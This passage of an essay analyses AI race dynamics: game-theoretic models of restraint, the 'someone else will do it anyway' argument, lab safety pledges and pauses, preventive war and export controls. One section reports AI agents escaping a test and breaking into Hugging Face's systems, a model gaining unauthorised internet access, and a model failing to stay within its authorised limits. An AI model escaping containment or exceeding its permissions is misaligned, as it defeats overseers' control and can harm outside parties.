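If v is 0.5 and each side would notice the other rushing in time to join in, with a one in four chance of still finishing first, the confidence each needs that the other will hold back falls from 46 to 23 percent. This is because a side loses less if it holds back while the other rushes, and gains less by rushing first. More rivals make restraint harder. With five rivals and the same payoffs, each would have to be about 86 percent likely to hold back for there to be a 46 percent chance that all five did.

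Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects might also be more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong. If v is 0.5 and the risk of extinction when both rush is above about 73 percent, the first mover should hold back even if her rival is certain to rush. She may also have reason to hold back if she is the less careful of the two. If the 50 and 60 percent risks were swapped, she should let a rushing rival win as long as v is above 0.8.

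Grace describes another case in which it's better not to race, even though the rival is racing. The rival spends everything on speed, an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of the first mover's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. In Grace's model, the first mover should spend everything on safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe one.

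All this assumes that both sides see the danger. Suppose v is 0.5 and the rival agrees that going slowly carries a 10 percent risk, but thinks rushing carries only a 20 percent risk, whichever side does it. He values rushing alone at 0.8 and shared restraint at 0.68, so he will rush even if he trusts the first mover completely. He values a race at only 0.6, so he would still prefer an enforceable agreement, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma for him. It would be a stag hunt only if he put the risk of rushing above 32.5 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even people who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and says that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control.

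A rival who denies the risk altogether fits neither game. He values rushing alone at 1, and shared restraint and a race both at 0.75, so he will rush whatever the first mover does. An agreement to go slowly would only delay him. The first mover needs to be 46 percent confident that her rival will hold back, and she can't be if she thinks there is more than a 54 percent chance that he denies the risk, even if any other kind of rival would certainly hold back. More trust wouldn't help, because he expects to do better by rushing even if she holds back. She would have to convince him that the danger is real.

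## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A first mover who expects a rival to rush ahead regardless of what she does may conclude that she might as well take the step herself. Scientists have long used this argument to justify working on weapons, and in 2026 AI executives and a US Treasury secretary used versions of it in public. It usually conflates three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

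### No difference, worse hands, too little time

People who say that someone else will do it anyway may mean that refusing changes nothing, because somebody else would take the same step at about the same time and with the same result. They may mean that refusing puts the technology in worse hands, or that it delays the step by too little time to matter. These claims can't all be true of one case. If the technology would go to somebody more reckless, for instance, then refusing makes a difference, though a bad one. But people can easily switch from one claim to another when somebody questions the first.

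The claim that refusing changes nothing requires near-certainty that somebody else will go ahead. Suppose that going ahead carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that if the first mover refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that somebody else takes the same risk. Her refusal lowers the total risk from 10 to 9 percent. With eight billion people at risk, that reduces expected deaths by 80 million, so she has a very strong reason to refuse even when somebody else is very likely to act.

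To show that refusing would leave the technology to someone less careful, she has to compare her precautions with those of whoever would act next. The next to act may not be the rival she fears most, who could be years behind. She also has to allow for the chance that nobody else acts. If her risk is 10 percent, refusing makes things worse only when the other party's risk exceeds the figure in the table.

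| Chance that someone else acts | Risk above which refusing makes things worse |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 40.0% |

How much the time gained matters depends on the size of her lead and on what people would do with it. In the earlier example of an AI launch, where the risk starts at 20 percent and research lowers it by 10 percent a year, a six-month delay raises humanity's chance of survival from 80.0 to 80.6 percent, which saves about 46 million lives in expectation. If nobody did any safety research in those months, the delay would do slight harm, because everyone would face the background risk for longer.

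The best evidence on whether one scientist among thousands would be replaced comes from the labour market. If she turns down a job, the employer usually fills it, but may have to pay more, and the person who takes it leaves a vacancy elsewhere. If employers and scientists respond equally strongly to changes in pay, each scientist who leaves a field reduces the number working in it by about half a person.

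### Bernard Williams's chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

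Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. According to Williams, they have to say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks many people would doubt that this could be the right answer at all.

Williams traces the utilitarian answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that were true, the other chemist's zeal would be George's concern just as his own work is. Williams objects that people build their lives around certain commitments. If George must drop his commitments whenever other people's plans make that the best course, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

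Williams accepts that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams accepts that Jim should probably do it, and objects only to the idea that the answer is obvious.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that George's refusal is self-indulgent, because his clear conscience does not help the people the weapons will kill and his refusal harms them if the zealous chemist speeds up the research. Williams answered in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, that the refusal is self-indulgent if George is mainly concerned with being the sort of person who refuses, but not if he refuses out of concern for the people the weapons harm.

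The consequentialist can also question the older chemist's prediction, although Williams stipulates that it is true. George does good in the laboratory only if he is worse at the job than the other man would be. He would have to keep this up for years without his employers noticing and replacing him with the other man. He might also come to want promotion, or get used to the work. Anyone who justifies holding a real job by saying that someone else would do more harm in it needs a reason to think that this will stay true.

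Two Anthropic researchers faced a similar choice in September 2026 and decided differently, despite agreeing about the risk. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon resigned rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI behave as intended, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and he didn't resign with Coxon.

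Anthropic may replace Coxon with somebody who worries less, but his resignation prompted a senior colleague to state the risk in public, and hiring a replacement cannot undo that. People who claim that refusing changes nothing tend to overlook such effects because they consider only who does the work.

Williams's argument fits people like Coxon better than it fits companies, because a company has no life to build around its convictions. The argument does apply to a company's staff, and if enough of them refuse, the company can't go ahead.

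### Harm that people do together

Jonathan Glover took up the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He quotes the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that an honest person may have to let lies enter and even rule the world, but not through him. Glover contrasts this principle with judging an act by the difference it makes, then shows that people often miscalculate that difference.

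In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. The next week the bandits have qualms. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can tell whether a bowl has one bean more or less, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet each bandit can claim that he has done nobody any noticeable harm. Glover counts an unnoticeable harm as a fraction of a noticeable one. Each bandit has then done a hundredth of the harm of a lost meal to each of a hundred people, which adds up to one whole meal, the same as the week before.

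This is a good reply to the claim that a delay is too short to matter. A company that brings a dangerous technology forward by one week can say that nobody will notice, but 52 such weeks add up to a year. But it does not answer the claim that somebody else would have done the same. If a second bandit would have eaten every bean that the first one left, the villagers would have gained nothing from the first bandit's restraint.

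Derek Parfit addressed that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, so if we consider only the difference each act made, neither did wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes bystanders.

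Both gunmen in this example fire, whereas George's rival would take the job only if George turned it down. If George takes it, the two chemists have not acted together, so they have no joint act to share the blame for. AI companies are closer to the gunmen, since several of them are building similar systems at the same time. Each may be right that its own refusal would change little, but only because the others are going ahead, partly because they believe the same about their own refusals. Parfit's principle explains how the companies could all be acting wrongly, but it doesn't show that one of them would do any good by stopping alone.

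Parfit also thought that replacements sometimes matter. In another of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A rescuer could be the fourth, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes, a fifth person will take her place on the platform. She should go, because the miners will be saved either way, but the ten will die if she stays. Crediting her with a quarter of the miners would wrongly make staying seem better, because 25 is more than ten.

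A developer that discounts the harm it does because rivals would do it anyway has to discount the good it does for the same reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists AI's benefits among his reasons against stopping or pausing, and expects them to be enormous in medicine and science. But if another company would build the same AI at the same time, patients would get the same treatments even if Anthropic refused to build it.

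Amodei's main case avoids this mistake. He argues that the existence of a careful company lowers the total risk, because rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He is claiming that Anthropic makes a difference, so he needs evidence of what rivals would have done without it. He says that after a few recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He also admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field. The net effect depends on which of these is larger, and nobody has measured either.

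### A policy for everyone in the same position

A first mover might ask what everyone in her position should do, rather than what her own refusal would change. Carlsmith gives this as one reason a developer might leave a race. The developer acts on the policy she hopes all developers would adopt, even if she doesn't expect them to.

The effect of such a policy depends on how it is worded. Suppose five laboratories adopt the rule that a laboratory should go ahead if it is more careful than those that would otherwise act. If each believes that it is the most careful, all five go ahead, and at least four of them are mistaken. The rule fails to restrain them because each laboratory judges for itself whether it is careful enough to qualify.

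A stricter rule is that nobody goes ahead until outsiders agree that the step is safe. In the earlier example of five independent parties, the yearly hazard falls from 22.6 percent to zero if all five follow this rule, but only to 18.5 percent if just one does. If that one is the most careful of the five, whoever does act will on average be more dangerous.

The claim that one refusal makes no difference doesn't count against a policy of this kind, because the policy doesn't depend on the effect of any single refusal. The claim that refusing leaves the technology in worse hands still does. Somebody who refuses on these grounds, knowing that a more reckless rival will act, accepts a worse result for the sake of a rule that the rival ignores. The policy is easier to defend if rivals are likely to copy the refusal or are reasoning in the same way.

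A decision-maker can also promise to hold back for as long as the others do. This may be enough in a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back if the other does. But it leaves open what she should do once somebody has refused to join, which is when people usually say that someone else will do it anyway.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a promise that depends on what competitors do.

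Anthropic says it had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, although the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, those with the weakest would "set the pace" and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

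That is a worse-hands argument. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made a looser one when he told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competition could be a commercial reason rather than a safety one, since losing customers hurts Anthropic whether or not it makes anyone less safe.

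The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though this promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

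Suppose instead that Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless. Neither promise would apply, so Anthropic could choose to pause but would not have committed to it. Its staff would also be under most pressure to continue in this situation.

Anthropic's policy makes the worse-hands argument harder to use casually. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must report what it knows about those companies' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and a separate oversight trust must all approve it. These reports provide the right kind of evidence, but they still rely on Anthropic's judgment of its own rivals.

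According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied up because he expected to want to break free. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. If rivals draw the same lesson, dropping the pledge has made them a little more likely to go ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

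### "The Chinese won't pause"

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the argument to a whole country on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, according to Axios. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he was speaking at a Breitbart News event and said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

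Bessent has also made the other two claims. He told a congressional committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In April he had put the American lead at three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, and a lead that short would leave little time for a pause.

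Some of Bessent's other statements weaken the case. He told the same committee that Chinese developers copy American models by training on their answers, and that the United States has a substantial lead in advanced chips. If so, an American pause would also slow China down, since its companies would have no newer models to copy and would still be short of chips. China could catch up, but pulling far ahead, which is what Bessent fears, would be harder.

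His statement also treats China's choice as fixed. An American official deciding whether to pause needs to know what China would do if the United States paused, and China's behaviour during a race is poor evidence of that. Chinese commentators can make the same argument about other countries. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying that China pushes ahead because it will never allow any country to dominate AI.

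By November the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. So nobody has yet tested whether China would pause if the United States did.

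### Spending a lead and dropping out

A single company can hold back in two ways, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead and dropping out of the race. A company burns a lead when it uses its lead to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. It drops out when it slows or stops even though others will overtake it. It might drop out because it thinks the danger is too great, because it refuses to be the one to destroy humanity even if somebody else will, or because leaving eases the pressure on everyone else. The second reason is close to Solzhenitsyn's principle.

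OpenAI paused training or held back a release several times in 2026. In July its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

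The second training pause ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, but they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for these.

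OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The pause can't have been ruinous, because in December thezvi's *AI #197* called the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's experience suggests that one company can stop for some weeks and remain among the leaders, but it is little evidence about a year-long pause.

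Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that the company said it would wait longer if its security was still not good enough in January.

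At the rate of safety progress in the AI launch example, six weeks would lower the risk only from 20 to 19.8 percent. Anthropic is trying to raise that rate by moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. This looks like using up a lead to work on safety. Carlsmith points out that if every company races to build a lead it can use up later, none of them may have much of a lead.

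In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In the November sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that safe AI is possible.

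Only the point about authoritarian states depends on somebody else going ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with people who want a pause is about rivals, and better evidence or an agreement could settle it. If he wouldn't, his case rests on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and doesn't depend on China's plans. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has partly answered the same question. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) reports that he told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories.

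Both companies have said they would drop out in certain circumstances. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. OpenAI wrote in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI's commitment is a policy for everyone in the same position, and as worded it doesn't depend on whether others adopt it. But each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met, and by then it might have far more to lose. Anthropic withdrew its earlier pledge before the situation it was worried about had arisen.

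If OpenAI dropped out, it would no longer add to the danger, and it could still publish safety research for others to use. But the remaining companies could go on building superintelligence, and OpenAI would have less influence over how they did it.

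## Stopping others by force or by denying them materials

A developer that drops out of a race leaves the others free to continue. A first mover who thinks a technology is too dangerous for anyone to have may therefore try to stop her rivals by attacking their facilities or cutting off the materials they need. A preventive attack uses force to keep another party from gaining a capability. Unlike a pre-emptive attack, it can come years before the rival can act.

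### Why the stronger side may fight now

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would normally leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep its later demands modest. Once stronger, it will gain by breaking the promise, and no higher authority can make it comply. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

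The version in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is easy to put into numbers. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year. The stronger state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but its rival is about to acquire a weapon that will cut that chance to 40 percent from next year on. The winner would take everything, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting now would therefore give the stronger state an average of 56 a year (70 percent of 80) and its rival 24. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 for the stronger state and 40 for its rival.

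But the split wouldn't last. From next year the rising state could expect 48 a year from a war, so it would demand at least that much, leaving the declining state at most 52. To compensate, the rising state can offer the whole 100 this year, but it can't credibly promise more than 52 in later years. If a benefit loses 5 percent of its value with each year's delay, the declining state values the best peace it can get at 1,088 and a war at 1,120, so it attacks.

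A shift in power is more dangerous when it is large and fast. For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no rise is large enough. If the 30-point rise in the example came gradually over ten years, the rising state could concede everything in the meantime, and the declining state would value that peace at about 1,425.

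In this account, neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or aims. The declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it wants to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon doubts that this reasoning often causes a war by itself. In 1914, for instance, fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

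### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States faced this choice between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviet Union to give in, but was prepared for the West to go to war if it didn't.

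The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, had few aircraft able to carry them, and didn't know where most of the Soviet nuclear plants were. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

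American leaders also thought they had more time. Groves had predicted that a Soviet bomb might take up to 20 years, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. In April 1950 a government strategy paper, NSC 68, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't force a surrender.

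The government itself proposed a block that would also bind the United States. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the Baruch Plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

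Each government asked the other to give up its advantage first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had already made the bomb a priority, so he might have refused any version.

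The advocates of force were right that the monopoly would be short, that the Soviet Union would reject controls, and that a Soviet bomb would make the United States more cautious. But Russell thought that a nuclear war would come sooner or later unless the Soviet Union was stopped from getting the bomb, and there has been none in the 77 years since the Soviet test. This is evidence against being sure that war would come, but it doesn't prove that the risk was small.

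They also said little about what would happen after a victory. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Defeating the Soviet Union would have removed one of the countries that could build a bomb. The United States would have had to police all the others indefinitely to prevent the bomb's spread rather than delay it.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

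The raid's effect on Iraq's desire for a bomb is less clear. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons programme without firmly committing to one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons and freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. In a 2005 article on Osirak, Dan Reiter cites estimates that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Foreign governments had little idea of its size until inspectors found and dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War.

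Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that Saddam already wanted a bomb in the late 1970s because he thought it would let him fight a conventional war against Israel. If so, the raid may have changed how Iraq pursued a bomb more than whether it pursued one. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but nobody knows whether it would have had one by then if Israel had left the reactor alone.

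A strike makes a government less able to build a weapon, but may make it more likely to choose to. Suppose a government has an 80 percent chance of becoming able to build a bomb within ten years, and a 25 percent chance of choosing to if it is able. The chance of a bomb is then 20 percent. If a strike destroys all its targets and halves the first figure to 40 percent, but raises the second to 75 percent, the chance of a bomb rises to 30 percent.

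### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recounts that American officials immediately disagreed about how much time the campaign had gained. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Miami Herald, 2026) gives the later view of US intelligence agencies. *The threat from Isfahan* (Israel National News) gives the view of Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's atomic energy commission for over 40 years.

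| Who made the estimate | Effect of the strikes |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked after three days | A delay of a few months |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Years |
| President Trump | Decades |
| Pentagon spokesman, about a week later | One to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | Time needed to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |
| Asculai | Perhaps no more than another two or three years |

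The intelligence agencies' figures imply a delay of about six months. They measure how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, so that time doesn't get shorter just because months pass. Estimates of one or two years may instead refer to the time needed to rebuild the whole programme. David Albright, a former UN inspector quoted in the Miami Herald article, thinks Israel's killing of nuclear scientists has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, so the agencies may be underestimating the delay.

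The United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026, but by May it had not changed the agencies' estimate. The American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and Iran's enriched uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. The stockpile is about 440 kilograms, enriched to 60 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thinks that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

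The strikes also left the rest of the world knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day and the inspection didn't take place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

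The IAEA also said in its November report that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. Its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

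By late November the discussion had turned to sites that nobody outside Iran could see into. Trump said on 26 November that Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, would be the first target of any new strikes, but that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise* (2026). Croucher reports that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into the mountain after the 2025 strikes. Satellite images can't show whether the centrifuges are there. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) describes another fortified site, which Iran began in December 2025 and has built unusually fast. That site has no proven link to nuclear work.

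So the strikes have delayed any Iranian bomb by at least some months, and perhaps a few years, but there is no sign that they have prevented one for good. It is also uncertain whether Iran was going to build one. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say it stopped work on a warhead in 2003. The strikes have not produced an agreement either. In July US intelligence analysts expected further attacks to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Asculai thinks that a lasting solution would need inspections and an Iranian decision to give up the bomb, and that even a new government might not make that decision.

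### What comparisons of past attacks show

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) compared attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War and found that they could delay a programme, but that the conditions behind past successes were unlikely to recur. An attack does most damage when a programme depends on a few visible buildings and on foreign suppliers who may refuse to replace them, as Syria's did when Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. Governments have since learned to spread their facilities out and bury them.

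In 2006, Reiter reviewed attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and concluded that they had generally done little to stop the spread of these weapons. Sabotage has a similar record. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

It is hard to judge an attack by whether the target later builds a bomb. Most nuclear weapons programmes ended without a bomb even though nobody attacked them, so an attacked programme that produces no bomb might have failed anyway. But Kreps and Fuhrmann found in an earlier study that governments mostly attack, or consider attacking, countries they have recently fought or strongly disagree with. Those countries tend to have the strongest reasons to want a bomb, so comparing attacked programmes with all others could make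 attacks look less effective than they are.

### Denying materials

Export controls are a milder way to block a technology than force, since they destroy no facilities and kill nobody directly. They work best when the rival can't make the item and few others sell it. They usually delay the rival, and the length of the delay depends on how soon it finds a substitute.

In the late 1970s, Pakistan's agents bought parts for its centrifuge programme from European companies. When Britain stopped sales of the inverters that control a centrifuge's motor, Pakistan looked for the components separately and learned to build the inverters itself. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many countries could now make simple centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, controls on parts can slow a determined government but can't stop it from getting a bomb.

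The controls with the most influence on AI are the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, responded by designing slower versions that complied with the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of these slower chips. Some observers took this as proof that the controls had failed, although DeepSeek's founder had said a few months earlier that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smuggling also weakens the controls, though its scale is poorly known. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024.

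Controls on chipmaking machines may last longer than controls on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has not let ASML sell those machines to China. Chinese manufacturers have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, at greater cost.

A simple calculation shows how long a chip shortage might delay a laboratory. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds every year. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power then reaches the same level about two years later. If domestic chips raise its share to a third, the delay falls to one year. The delay falls further if the laboratory learns from the leader's published research or trains on answers from the leader's models. Even with the controls, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind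 the best closed ones in 2026. That gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe by how much.

Export controls can also speed up the substitution they are meant to prevent. A Chinese chip company, for example, gains customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia. This may not matter to a first mover who needs to delay a rival for only two years, but it should matter to one who wants to keep the rival dependent for twenty.

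Denying materials can lead to war, too. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, when it froze Japanese assets and cut off the supply in response to Japan's expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders expected their navy to run short of fuel within about two years. They decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. The embargo had made Japan a declining power with a reason to fight at once. In Powell's terms, the danger of an embargo depends on the size and speed of the loss of power it causes, so it is safer to tighten the embargo gradually and leave the rival in a tolerable position.

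### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

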